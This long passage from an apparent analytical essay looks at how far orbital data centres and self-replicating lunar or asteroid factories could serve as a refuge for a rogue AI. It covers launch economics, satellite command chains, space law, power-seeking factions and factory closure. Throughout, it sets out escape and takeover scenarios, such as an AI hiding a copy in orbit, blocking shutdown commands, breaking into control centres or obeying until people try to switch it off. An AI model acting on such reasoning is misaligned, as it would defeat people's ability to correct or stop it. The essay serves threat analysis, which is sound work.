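Many of these arguments concern an AI with a good chance of winning on Earth. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that classic accounts of AI risk often assume an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If that assumption is wrong, an AI has to weigh its chance of success against the consequences of failure.

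An AI that expected to lose might want a reserve in space even if Earth was better in every other respect. It could send a copy of itself away and keep building up its position on Earth. The reserve could be much smaller than an outpost meant to outgrow Earth, and it might not need any industry of its own. The copy would have to outlast the people searching for it, or at least survive until there were computers on Earth it could return to.

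## The case that people would build the refuge and hand it over

The third view is that people would build the refuge themselves, so an AI would have no need to escape. Companies and governments might start with computers and later add robots and factories, letting AI manage more and more of the equipment because it works faster than human operators and costs less. The danger depends on who can still give the equipment orders, which might be a company, a government, a few people inside either or, eventually, only the AI.

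A serious objection to a secret seed is that somebody would notice the launch. This view avoids that objection because companies would launch the equipment openly, with shareholders' money. But it depends on companies building far more in space than they have so far, and on what they build being able to survive without them.

### What has flown and what companies have only proposed

The largest plan belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which took over his AI company, xAI, early in 2026. On 30 January, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for up to one million data-centre satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km (FCC, 2026). The FCC approved a version of the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November. SpaceX must have its first satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full number by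 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The company needs further approval to launch any of them above 600 km, and the planned orbits reach about 1,000 km. Musk has promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*.

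SpaceX may never launch a million satellites. Operators sometimes ask for more satellites than they intend to build, to keep their options open, according to a Reuters story carried in HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026). About 17,000 satellites exist today, just over 11,000 of them in SpaceX's internet network, Starlink. Amazon, which is building a rival network, has suggested that the full deployment could take centuries. Starship, the new rocket SpaceX is developing, carried 26 Starlink satellites on each of its first two orbital flights. At 26 per flight, a million satellites would take about 38,500 launches, or 265 years at the 145 Starship launches a year that regulators currently allow. Fuller loads and looser limits would shorten this a great deal. Even so, SpaceX has warned its investors that orbital AI computing is unproven and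 may never be profitable, as Via Satellite (2026) notes, citing Reuters.

SpaceX also asked to send some worn-out satellites into orbit around the Sun instead of burning them up in the atmosphere. The FCC postponed that decision and wants more evidence, according to *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Operators normally drain a satellite's batteries before abandoning it, which would leave an AI without power. If somebody skipped that step, a satellite with a few working chips would drift away from Earth with hardly anyone watching. It would have no spare parts, so at best it could hide a copy of the AI for some years.

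Starcloud has applied for 88,000 satellites. When the FCC accepted the application for review in March 2026, the company had flown one small test craft and was planning a larger one for 2027, according to Behind the Black's *A new startup proposes a giant 88,000 satellite data center constellation*. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has also applied.

Google presents Project Suncatcher as research. In *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, Beals (2026) announced the project's first launch, on 1 October, of a satellite built with the company Planet. It carries four of Google's AI chips and solar panels rated at about one kilowatt, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Techno-Science's *Google sent its AI chips into orbit* (2026) notes that, as of October, Google had published no figures on how well the chips were working. China's Three-Body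 constellation is further along, with 12 satellites in service, and its operators have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them.

Musk has also talked about factories on the Moon that would make AI satellites and fling them into space with an electromagnetic launcher. Of these plans, this one would come closest to a refuge, because such a factory might eventually replace satellites without any launches from Earth. It is also the least developed, since SpaceX's application covers only satellites orbiting Earth, and the company has not yet shown that it can refuel Starship in orbit, which it must do before it can land one on the Moon.

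| Project | In orbit by late 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | Nothing | Up to one million satellites, the first in late 2027 |
| Starcloud | One 60 kg test satellite with an Nvidia H100 | A larger test in 2027, then up to 88,000 satellites |
| Project Suncatcher (Google) | One prototype with four AI chips | Two satellites in 2027 to test laser links; later, clusters of 81 |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | Nothing | A constellation that still needs FCC approval |
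| Three-Body (China) | 12 satellites | A larger constellation |
| Lunar satellite factories (Musk) | Nothing | An idea, with no application to the FCC |

Together, the American projects have put five data-centre chips into orbit, far too few to run one of today's leading models. Even the proposed satellites would be better suited to running AI models than to training them. Training needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and Forethought estimates that today's laser links between satellites, at 1 to 100 gigabits per second, are orders of magnitude too slow. An AI run by people in orbit would probably still depend on data centres on Earth to train its next version, at least at first.

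### What a launch would have to cost

Forethought estimates that reaching orbit costs about $1,500 per kilogram and calculates how data centres in orbit would compare with those on the ground if that price fell. At $250, solar power in orbit would cost about as much as round-the-clock solar power from an off-grid site on the ground. At $100, the data centres would cost about the same overall, with a gigawatt of computing costing $35 billion over five years in orbit and $37 billion to $42.5 billion on the ground. At $50, the orbital data centre would cost about $30 billion, and power in orbit would be cheaper than any source now available on Earth. Cheaper launches couldn't reduce the total much further, because the chips alone cost $25.6 billion wherever they run.

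Whether launches get that cheap depends mostly on how often SpaceX can reuse each Starship:

cost per kilogram = (cost of building the rocket ÷ number of flights + cost of each flight) ÷ payload

Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million to fly. If both stages fly ten times, each launch costs $14 million and carries 150 tonnes, or $93 per kilogram. With 25 flights each and slightly cheaper operations, the cost falls to $51 per kilogram. If SpaceX reuses only the lower stage, called the booster, and discards the upper stage each time, the cost is $228 per kilogram. Boosters on SpaceX's older rocket, the Falcon 9, typically fly about 15 times, but the company has never reused an upper stage.

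These are SpaceX's own costs, and it can charge other companies more. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) puts the average launch cost in 2025 at just under $4,000 per kilogram. Google thinks its own satellites could make sense at about $200 per kilogram, a price it expects around 2035.

Starship has made progress since Forethought published these estimates in May 2026. The upper stage reached a stable orbit for the first time on 28 September, according to The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026). On the next flight, in November, it circled Earth 14 times, released its satellites and returned to Texas, where SpaceX caught it with the launch tower's arms. The booster veered away from the tower and destroyed itself offshore, as The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) reports. SpaceX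 has now caught three boosters and one upper stage, and has reflown two of the boosters. To reach $100 per kilogram, it would have to fly each upper stage about ten times without expensive repairs to the heat shield, which Musk has called the biggest remaining problem.

Forethought forecasts little orbital computing before 2030, but also gives a slow and a fast scenario. In the slow one, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts of computing in 2031, while companies may have built 100 gigawatts on the ground by 2030. In the fast one, up to 100 gigawatts is running in orbit by the end of 2030, after a year with more than 10,000 launches. The fast scenario has Starship deploying new Starlink satellites in 2026, which it has now done, but also requires rapid reuse by 2027. The autumn's flights make a large build-up in the early 2030s more likely, but give little reason to expect one sooner.

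Tokos (2026) is more sceptical in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, written for Brookings, a think tank whose donors include Amazon and Google. She cites an estimate that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, whereas Forethought thinks cooling would be fairly cheap. She also suspects that the plans are useful to SpaceX whether or not it carries them out. The company featured them prominently when it sold shares to the public in June, and investors soon valued it at nearly $3 trillion without clear proof that the technology worked.

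If Tokos is right about the engineering, an AI would have little in orbit to take over. But she also worries about concentration, which would get worse if the engineering succeeded. SpaceX already launches satellites for Starlink's main competitors. Anthropic has shown interest in orbital computing through a partnership with SpaceX, and by June Google was also discussing it with SpaceX. An AI company that rented computers on Starmind might need a competitor's help to switch off its own model.

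### Who can switch a satellite off

A satellite reports its position, temperature and battery charge to its operator's control centre, where people or software send back commands. A well-protected satellite checks a cryptographic code before acting on a command, to confirm that the operator sent it. One computer usually flies the satellite and manages its power, while separate equipment runs the AI models. The operator can therefore turn off the AI chips and keep the satellite flying, or steer it down to burn up in the atmosphere.

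In a March filing, SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that its data centres would rely almost entirely on laser links between satellites. Starmind would connect through Starlink, and the FCC allowed radio commands only as a backup in case the lasers failed, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026). An order to shut down one satellite would normally pass through other satellites. If a rogue AI controlled the whole network, it could block the order, and people would have to use radio instead. That would work only if they still had the right codes and the satellite's flight computer still executed their commands.

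Regulators and courts cannot switch off a satellite themselves. The FCC can cancel a licence and a judge can issue an order, but the operator's staff have to send the command. Governments can, however, put strong pressure on operators. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* recounts that commercial satellite companies stopped selling pictures of the region during the conflict between the United States and Iran, under pressure from the American government. Those companies still controlled their satellites and had a lot to lose by refusing.

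Satellites already make many decisions without human approval. The Starlink fleet manoeuvres to avoid other objects more than 300,000 times a year, about 35 to 40 times per satellite. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than one manoeuvre every second, too many for people to approve one by one. Automating these decisions needn't weaken human control, since the operator can still overrule the software or change its rules.

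People would have less control over the fleet if AI also took over the work on the ground. It might start by deciding which satellites to retire, then write their software updates, and later guard the command codes and interpret the satellites' reports. People would keep the formal right to shut the fleet down, but they would depend on the AI to carry out the order and to tell them honestly whether it had worked. A company could take each of these steps to save money without deciding to hand over command.

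Owners have a good reason to stay in control, because a satellite that ignores commands earns no money and may cause a collision. They would quickly notice an AI that disobeyed openly, but they might not notice one that worked well for years and disobeyed only when they tried to switch it off.

An AI could also take control of a whole fleet of orbital data centres, without launching anything, by breaking into a control centre. Forethought regards control centres and ground stations as the weak link in the security of orbital data centres. In 2022, attackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by exploiting a single weakness in the ground systems of the satellite company Viasat.

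Even full control of Starmind would not make it a refuge. If the satellites last five years, keeping a million of them in service takes 200,000 new ones a year. SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025. People could let the fleet run down by refusing to launch replacements, unless the AI also controlled the factories and launch sites. An AI with that much control would already be very powerful on Earth.

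They might also be reluctant to stop. By then many businesses and government agencies could rely on the fleet. Mathur's *Data centres in space?* reports that the chairman of the FCC already calls data centres "essential to sustaining America's leadership" in superintelligence. A government that thought this way might put off a shutdown until it was sure something had gone wrong. The delay would give the AI more time, and more satellites would go up while officials debated.

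### Whether orbit is a legal vacuum

Two articles of the Outer Space Treaty count against the claim in JURIST's commentary that computing in orbit falls into a legal vacuum, beyond the reach of any democratic audit. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its agencies and companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and keep supervising the companies' activities. Under Article VIII, a spacecraft stays under the jurisdiction and control of the state that registered it. A Starmind satellite on the American register would therefore be under American jurisdiction, just as xAI's data centre in Memphis is. The FCC's deadlines and debris rules are an example of a state using that authority.

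The commentary acknowledges that the United States has jurisdiction over SpaceX's hardware, and its best examples concern other countries. If a data breach on an American satellite exposed the records of people in India, an Indian court couldn't seize the server, and no treaty would oblige the United States to enforce India's privacy law. But an Indian court couldn't seize a server in Texas either. The commentary is right that no inspector can board a satellite, but inspectors can visit the operator's offices and control centre, and can examine the satellites before launch.

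Shipowners often register their ships in lenient countries, and satellite operators might try the same. Satellite operators have less choice, because only a state that took part in the launch, for example by arranging it or providing the site, can register a satellite. An American company would still need US government permission to launch.

A better criticism is that the treaty provides no means of enforcement. Marcuzzi and Terzi point out that no international body has jurisdiction over disputes arising from commercial activity in space. Enforcement therefore depends on the company's own government, and they expect governments that rely on one company to compete with a rival power to hold back. In the United States, oversight is also divided between the FCC, which handles radio frequencies, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which handles launches. Tokos argues that agencies don't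 coordinate well enough to test companies' claims. Neither agency's job obviously includes checking who could shut down an AI on board.

The law would be less clear for satellites made on the Moon. Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over registered objects "launched into outer space", and a satellite robots built from lunar metal would never have been launched from Earth. Article VI would still make a state responsible as long as one of its companies was running the work. If the company went bankrupt, as in Moravec's story about research robots in the asteroid belt, the state might be responsible for a factory that nobody could command.

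These rules would affect the people trying to stop a rogue AI, even though the AI would not obey them. The United States could lawfully disable a satellite on its own register. To disable it, another country would need American consent or some other justification, such as self-defence, and might lose time arguing its case.

### A narrow faction in command

The same rules could help a small faction. Jurisdiction belongs to the state, so a faction that had captured the government would have legal authority over every satellite on the state's register. It could order a company to run the faction's AI and keep everyone else out.

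A company's leaders could also be the faction. Marcuzzi and Terzi find that SpaceX's share of all mass launched into orbit rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025, and that it reached 94% within the American market. A single state-owned group has 93% of the Chinese market. They compare such firms with the British East India Company, which had a royal charter to trade and the power to make treaties, govern territory and wage war. Governments came to depend on chartered companies like it and usually reformed them only after a crisis. SpaceX has no such powers, but it controls rockets, satellites and a leading AI laboratory, and its Starlink network has become strategically important in the war in Ukraine.

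Nothing suggests that SpaceX or any of its competitors plans to use orbital AI this way. The worry is that a few people at the top of such a company, or whoever replaced them, could choose to do so.

Orbital computers would give a faction some protection from its own employees. On Earth, a data centre needs technicians and guards, any of whom might refuse to cooperate or cut the power. With nobody on site, the AI weights in an orbital data centre are harder to steal, but fewer people could stop an AI that was helping its owners seize power. Police could arrest the faction's leaders, but the satellites would keep running until somebody with the codes turned them off, and the leaders could refuse to hand over the codes.

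A company acting alone would still be weak. Its factories, launch sites and most of its staff are on the ground, where a government can seize them, and its satellites would wear out within years. A faction that controlled both the company and the government would be much harder to remove, because people at home would have few ways to resist it and rival states might have to attack the satellites. But such a faction would already control the police and the data centres on Earth, so the satellites would be an extra safeguard against a coup or an uprising rather than the source of its power.

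The faction would also have to trust its AI. To keep opponents from shutting the system down, the faction would want as few people as possible to hold the shutdown codes, and it might let the AI reject commands that seemed to have been sent under duress. If the AI later stopped obeying the faction, those precautions would keep everyone else from helping to shut it down.

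## How much of its own industry an outpost would have to make

A fleet such as Starmind would wear out within years if people stopped launching replacements. An outpost on the Moon or an asteroid could avoid this by making its own parts, and how long it survived would depend mainly on its closure. Engineers have studied closure since the late 1970s, mostly for lunar factories meant to supply people with energy and goods. Nobody has built one, but the designs are the best available guide to how big a seed would have to be.

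### What closure requires

Freitas and Zachary (1981) worked on the best-known design, a self-replicating lunar factory from a 1980 NASA summer study. They distinguish three kinds of closure. A factory has matter closure if it can dig up, refine and shape everything it is made of. It has energy closure if it can power all this work, including making more power equipment, and information closure if it can control every step without outside help.

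*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory that would make almost all its own parts from local material but would stop without astronauts, or operators on Earth, to run it. Storing the instructions for a factory that runs without people would be the easy part. Freitas and Zachary estimated that a full description of their factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Dealing with breakdowns that the instructions don't cover would be much harder.

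Matter closure gets difficult at the level of individual parts. A factory that makes electric motors needs insulated wire. The insulation may be plastic, so the factory also needs a chemical plant, and the plant has pumps and seals that some other machine has to make. Whether this chain ever ends depends on how many new kinds of part each kind calls for. If the average is m, then

kinds of part in the finished design = kinds in the first design ÷ (1 − m)

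A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000 if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. Earth's industry shows that the list can end, because the world's machines, run by people, make all the world's machines. But Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows how small such an economy could be.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives the example of Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of a car. The complex covered 1,100 acres and employed tens of thousands of people to make cars, which are much simpler than a second such complex would be.

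According to the summer study's report, NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), a factory must also make enough of each part and make it faster than it wears out.

Measuring closure by mass hides how much a few light parts matter. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) lists 7.7 tonnes of equipment for a first lunar workshop. Only about 390 kg of that is electronics, so a workshop that could copy everything else would have 95% closure by mass. Yet none of the copies would work, because every excavator, printer and robot on the list needs a controller. If the workshop could also make nine-tenths of its electronics by mass, closure would rise to 99.5%, but the copies still wouldn't work if the missing tenth included the computer chips.

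Engineers use the word "vitamins" for parts that a factory needs in small amounts but has to import, after the substances that a body needs but cannot make. Computer chips are the usual example because the equipment that makes them is so heavy compared with the product. Freitas and Merkle quote an estimate that it takes many tons of machinery to produce a few ounces of chips. Ball bearings and precision instruments are other examples. A factory supplying people on Earth would sensibly import all of these, but an outpost that people were trying to shut down could not count on deliveries.

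### How much an outpost would need to import

If closure by mass stays constant, the arithmetic is short:

imports = mass of new equipment × (1 − closure)

An outpost that grows from 100 tonnes to 100,000 needs 99,900 tonnes of new equipment. If it makes 90% of that mass itself (90% closure), the other 9,990 tonnes must come from Earth. A 1,000-tonne outpost whose equipment lasts ten years has to replace 100 tonnes a year to maintain itself. At 99% closure it needs to import 1 tonne of that each year, so a 20-tonne stockpile would last 20 years.

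| Closure by mass | Imports to grow from 100 to 100,000 tonnes | Starship launches to deliver them to the Moon | Yearly imports to maintain 1,000 tonnes | How long a 20-tonne stockpile lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,990 tonnes | 260 | 10 tonnes | 2 years |
| 99% | 999 tonnes | 26 | 1 tonne | 20 years |
| 99.99% | 10 tonnes | 1 | 10 kg | 2,000 years |

The launch numbers assume 150 tonnes per Starship and 3.9 tonnes in low Earth orbit for each tonne that reaches the Moon. These numbers are optimistic, because some of the arriving mass would be empty tanks and engines.

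An outpost's stockpile of imported parts can't support both growth and repairs for long. At 99% closure, adding 2,000 tonnes of equipment would use up a 20-tonne stockpile, leaving nothing for repairs. An outpost cut off early would probably do best to stay small.

These figures assume that equipment fails at a steady rate, that spare parts keep indefinitely, and that the stockpile contains exactly the parts that will break. If one essential part runs out, 19 tonnes of other parts can't replace it. The growth figures also ignore equipment that wears out during the expansion. Recycling could reduce some imports, since the copper in a broken motor can be reused, but a burnt-out chip is of little use as raw material.

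An AI outpost has a further problem because much of its equipment is computers. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 tonnes are computers that last five years and the rest lasts ten. Each year it must replace 95 tonnes of ordinary equipment and 10 tonnes of computers. If it can make everything except computers, closure is about 90%, and the 20-tonne stockpile lasts two years. If it can also make the computers' racks, cooling and wiring, and chips are only 1% of the computers' mass, it needs just 100 kg of chips a year. By this arithmetic, the stockpile would then last 200 years.

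The 1% is only an illustration, but it shows why an AI might not need a chip factory if it had a large enough supply of chips and enough industry to build everything around them. Such an outpost would still have a limited life, and it couldn't grow much without using up its chips sooner.

### The Moon and the asteroids as sources of material

How much rock a factory has to dig depends on how much of each element its machines contain and how much of it the ground contains:

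rock per kilogram of machine = element's share of the machine ÷ (its share of the rock × fraction recovered)

NASA's figures for soil on the dark lunar plains are 13.2% iron and 14.4 parts per million copper, and its engineers assumed that the factory would recover 93% of each element. Extracting the iron for a machine that is half iron therefore takes about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. If the machine is also 1% copper, extracting the copper takes almost 750 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. A factory that extracts its elements one after another from the same soil only has to dig enough for the scarcest one.

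The NASA team used this method to compare factory designs. A factory that used all 84 elements in the team's estimate of what American industry consumes would have to process 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of product to reach full materials closure. A design restricted to 18 elements would need 45 kg. Every design could reach 90% closure with 2 to 14 kg, so most of the digging would go towards the last 10%. An outpost could avoid much of this work by doing without some elements, for example by using aluminium wire instead of copper, although its motors would be bulkier.

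Lunar soil has very little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen, at 104, 95 and 55 parts per million. The Moon formed hot and lost most of the substances that evaporate easily, and much of what the soil now has of these three elements came from the solar wind. Factories use them in plastics, lubricants and many industrial chemicals. The NASA design would dissolve minerals with hydrofluoric acid, which contains hydrogen and fluorine, both scarce in lunar soil. The factory would have to recover nearly all its acid or devote much of its capacity to replacing it.

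Craters near the Moon's poles that never get sunlight may solve part of this problem. In 2009 NASA crashed a rocket stage into one and found about 5.6% water in the material the impact threw up, along with compounds of carbon and nitrogen. Metzger and colleagues conclude that the Moon has every element that industry needs. But the ice lies in darkness at temperatures below −150°C, and the best sites for solar power are on high ground nearby, so an outpost would have to work in both places.

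Asteroids vary much more in composition than the Moon does. Some are largely metal, some are stony, and others are dark and rich in carbon, with water bound in clay. The carbon-rich ones never got hot enough to lose their carbon and water. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back samples from one of them, the near-Earth asteroid Bennu. The samples contain about 4.5% carbon, more than 400 times the share in lunar soil, and over 20 times as much nitrogen as lunar soil does.

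Metal is also easier to get on some asteroids than on the Moon. These asteroids contain grains or lumps of iron and nickel that machines could collect with magnets and melt, whereas nearly all the Moon's iron is chemically bound in minerals. Tolley reports that SpaceFab, the asteroid-mining start-up, chose metal over water because most near-Earth asteroids have little water. Asteroids farther from the Sun have more water but are harder to reach.

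An outpost might therefore find it hard to get both metal and water from one easily reached asteroid. It could settle on a carbon-rich body such as Bennu and extract iron from minerals, as it would on the Moon, or it could mine two asteroids and carry material between them. The Moon has both metals and ice, and its gravity makes loose material easier to handle, but it is also much easier for people to reach.

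### Four designs

The NASA summer study planned to land a 100-tonne seed on the Moon. Robots would spend the first year melting soil into a basalt floor and setting up the factory, which would be 120 metres across under a roof of solar panels. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around it. Inside the factory, one set of machines would extract elements, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts to expand the factory. The design included a 7-tonne plant for making chips. Today a single machine that prints the most advanced chips weighs more than the whole seed.

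According to Freitas and Merkle, the team aimed for complete closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information. The team didn't show that a real factory would meet this goal. However, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) quotes a factory mass, apparently the same 100 tonnes, that assumed only 80% closure, and adds that a fully closed factory would be heavier. At 80% closure, each new 100-tonne factory would need 20 tonnes from Earth.

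The 100-tonne figure was a trial value. Freitas and Zachary say they chose it because NASA could plausibly land that much on the Moon, some of the machinery could hardly be made smaller, and the figure fell between 433 tonnes for an earlier interstellar probe and 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-replicating lunar factories. NASA's former head had also used it in public. They chose the replication time of one year in much the same way and called their masses "only crude estimates".

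They calculated that the factory's output could reach about a million tonnes a year within ten years. This assumes that every existing machine helps to build the next factory, which joins in as soon as it is ready. If only the organisation of the work changed, so that each factory built its own copy once a year after a year of setting up, the total after ten years would be about 51,000 tonnes, roughly a twentieth as much.

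Metzger and colleagues thought industry could start with much less. Their first landing would bring a 7.7-tonne workshop, including three humanoid robots operated by people on Earth. The workshop would then build a cruder one, which would have to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same job because its metals would be poor. Later generations would advance from roughly eighteenth-century machinery to modern industry. The workshops would make 90% of their electronics by the third generation and all of them by the sixth, with chips last.

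In the slower version of the plan, people would send 12 tonnes to the Moon over about 20 years, and the lunar industry would end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In the faster version, 41 tonnes from Earth would grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Each robot in the first workshop has 15 kg of electronics. At that rate, 100,000 robots would need 1,500 tonnes of electronics from Earth if none could be made on the Moon. The launch mass therefore stays low only if the lunar industry starts making electronics early enough.

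The model is also sensitive to how fast the machines work. It assumes that each 3D printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At that speed, a generation could take as long as ten years. Metzger's team suggests casting many of the parts, which is much faster than printing them. Growth also falls more than tenfold if the time with usable sunlight is cut from 70% to 40%.

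Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, thinks that two parts 3D-printed from lunar material, an electric motor and a vacuum tube, could serve as the basis for almost every machine. Motors would drive the diggers, pumps, printers and arms, and vacuum tubes would replace transistors in their control circuits. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats near-complete closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical requirement. Early versions would still rely on Earth for circuits, actuators and sensors, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*.

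Ellery's approach would make it easier for a mining colony to become self-sufficient but would do little for an AI's own computers. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors. Replacing each one with a one-gram vacuum tube would take 80,000 tonnes of tubes, not counting the equipment to power them. An AI could use tubes to control its simpler machines and save imported chips for itself.

The smallest design, from Borgue and Hein's *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), is a probe that would weigh under 100 kg and could copy an estimated 70% of its mass, including much of its structure. Microchips and other small electronic components would come from Earth. Borgue and Hein found that printers able to make solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kg, while the lightest metal printers weigh under 20 kg. *An Economic Analysis of Near-Term Self-Replicating Probes for Space Exploration*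 (2021), a follow-up, says that a probe like this cannot replicate indefinitely. A 100 kg probe would use 30 kg of imported parts for each copy, so 300 kg would be enough for ten copies.

| Design | Mass sent from Earth | Closure | Time to make a copy | What still comes from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA summer study's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 100% of materials, parts and energy, as a goal | 1 year, assumed | Possibly control; a later account implies 20% of each copy's mass |
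| Staged lunar industry | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12 to 41 tonnes in total | 100% by the sixth generation, modelled | About 2 years per generation, assumed | Operators and electronics, with chips last |
| Ellery's printed motors and vacuum tubes | Depends on the final design | Nearly 100%, as a goal | Not established | Circuits, actuators and sensors at first |
| Small self-replicating probe | Under 100 kg | 70%, estimated | Not established | Microchips and other electronics |

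Only a few of these numbers, such as the composition of lunar soil and the printing speeds of commercial machines, come from measurements. Metzger's team also based its excavators and chemical plants partly on prototypes tested on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii. But the growth rates and the dates when each part can first be made are assumptions, and the model doesn't include the cost of developing the technology.

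Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) questions whether closure by mass is the right place to start. It asks whether anyone has worked out a complete process for turning asteroid rock into finished iron parts, including every tool and chemical, without supplies from Earth. It also asks how a factory without organic materials would insulate its wires and package its chips. The writer suspects that if engineers ruled out all vitamins (parts supplied from Earth), the seed might grow too heavy to launch. Whether or not that is right, a design that shows metal refining as a single block leaves out most of what could go wrong.

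### What machines can already do

Some steps of such a factory are much further along than others. Extracting oxygen is one of the more advanced. The MOXIE device on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of it from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. Getting oxygen and metals out of lunar soil is harder, and engineers have done it mainly with imitation soil on Earth. Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells and wire from such material. These experiments suggest that the chemistry works, but they don't show how long the equipment would last on the Moon, where the dust is sharp and gets into moving parts.

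3D printing in orbit is routine on a small scale. A printer that makes plastic parts has worked on the International Space Station since 2016, and in 2024 a European machine there printed the first metal part in space. Both used material launched from Earth. On the ground, the company Planetary Resources printed a small object from powdered meteorite, as Borgue and Hein mention. Turning raw rock into good metal powder and then into a reliable part, all in space, would be a much bigger step.

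The gap is widest in mining. Large mines in Australia already use driverless trucks that staff supervise from a distant city, but people still maintain the trucks. In space, robots have brought back a total of about 4 kg of material from the Moon and asteroids. The NASA seed would need about 12 tonnes of soil a day even with the 18-element design. In March 2025 an American lander carried a drill to look for ice near the Moon's south pole, but it landed on its side and the drill couldn't reach the ground.

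Robots already help to build robots. Freitas and Zachary describe plans by the Japanese company FANUC for a factory where robots would make other robots, supervised by about 100 people. FANUC has run such factories for decades, but they get their steel and chips from other companies. Laboratory machines that assemble copies of themselves also start from prefabricated parts. Both automate the last stage of manufacturing, but an outpost would have to do all the earlier stages as well.

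No machine is known to have made a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Anyone who built one would probably test it on Earth first, where engineers could repair whatever failed. The test would also give people some warning, although they might not be alarmed if a company built the machine openly to supply a Moon base.

### The smallest seed, and what advanced AI might change

In the preprint *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) tried to estimate how long it would be before AI systems could maintain themselves without people. He listed 21 technologies they would need, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and self-replication. He had ChatGPT and Gemini rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 5 for AIs with human help, AIs alone on Earth and AIs alone in space. A rating of 5 meant that the technology might take more than a century.

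In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased, and AIs alone in space would need more than a century. The fifth run, with Gemini, reversed the order and suggested that AIs alone in space could manage within a few decades. It also implied that human help would make self-repair harder to achieve, which is so odd that Gemini may have used the scale backwards. Yamakawa offers possible explanations, such as the stable environment near Earth, but the temperature of spacecraft there can change by more than a hundred degrees as they pass in and out of sunlight.

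The ratings also assume that someone has already solved the basic problem of building facilities in space, so they leave out much of what an outpost would have to do. Yamakawa himself warns against trusting them too much. The technologies make a useful checklist, but the dates are not evidence about when a refuge could exist.

The engineering studies give a better idea of the seed's size, though not a minimum. The lowest serious figure for starting an industry is Metzger's 7.7 tonnes, which assumes further deliveries and help from operators on Earth. The slower version of his model levels off at around 100 tonnes before it reaches full closure, and his team takes this as a sign that the NASA study had the right order of magnitude. The agreement is weak support, because both numbers depend on assumptions about machines nobody has built. About 100 tonnes is a reasonable planning figure for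 an outpost that could make most of its own mass while importing its chips, but the studies don't establish a figure for one that needs no imports.

An AI that only wanted to last a few decades might do without industry. If 100 tonnes of equipment lasts ten years, an outpost that makes nothing needs 10 tonnes of spares a year. It could run for 20 years on 200 tonnes of spares, provided that its robots could fit them. The equipment and spares together would weigh 300 tonnes, or about eight Starship launches to the Moon on the same optimistic assumptions. This is far more plausible with present technology than a factory that copies itself, but people would only have to wait for the outpost to stop working.

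Advanced AI would help most with information closure. Metzger's plan needs a growing and expensive workforce to steer robots from Earth, which an outpost run by a capable AI could do without. In 2020, Borgue and Hein considered AI the main limit on self-replicating probes, but AI has improved a lot since. The main limit may now be the lack of robots that can work for years without people and of machines that can make precise parts from poor materials.

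AI could also shrink the seed by improving its design. Software can quickly search through huge numbers of possible parts, materials and processes to fill the gaps in a factory. An AI might find designs that use fewer elements, or machines that do several jobs. But simulation couldn't replace every physical test, such as whether a bearing lasts ten years in lunar dust, and metal takes time to melt however good the design is. Advanced nanotechnology could remove many of these limits, if it is possible.

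A capable AI could therefore make a 100-tonne seed much more productive than the one NASA's engineers imagined. But the seed would also have to support the AI's own computing, whereas the engineers' factory needed only enough computing to run its machines.

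## Whether an outpost could make its own computer chips

Chips are the hardest thing for an outpost to make, but they are among the easiest to bring because they weigh so little. Importing them barely affects closure. The silicon processor in an Nvidia H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and is less than a millimetre thick. It weighs about 1.5 g, or about 3 g with the memory chips beside it, while the server around it weighs roughly 16 kg per processor.

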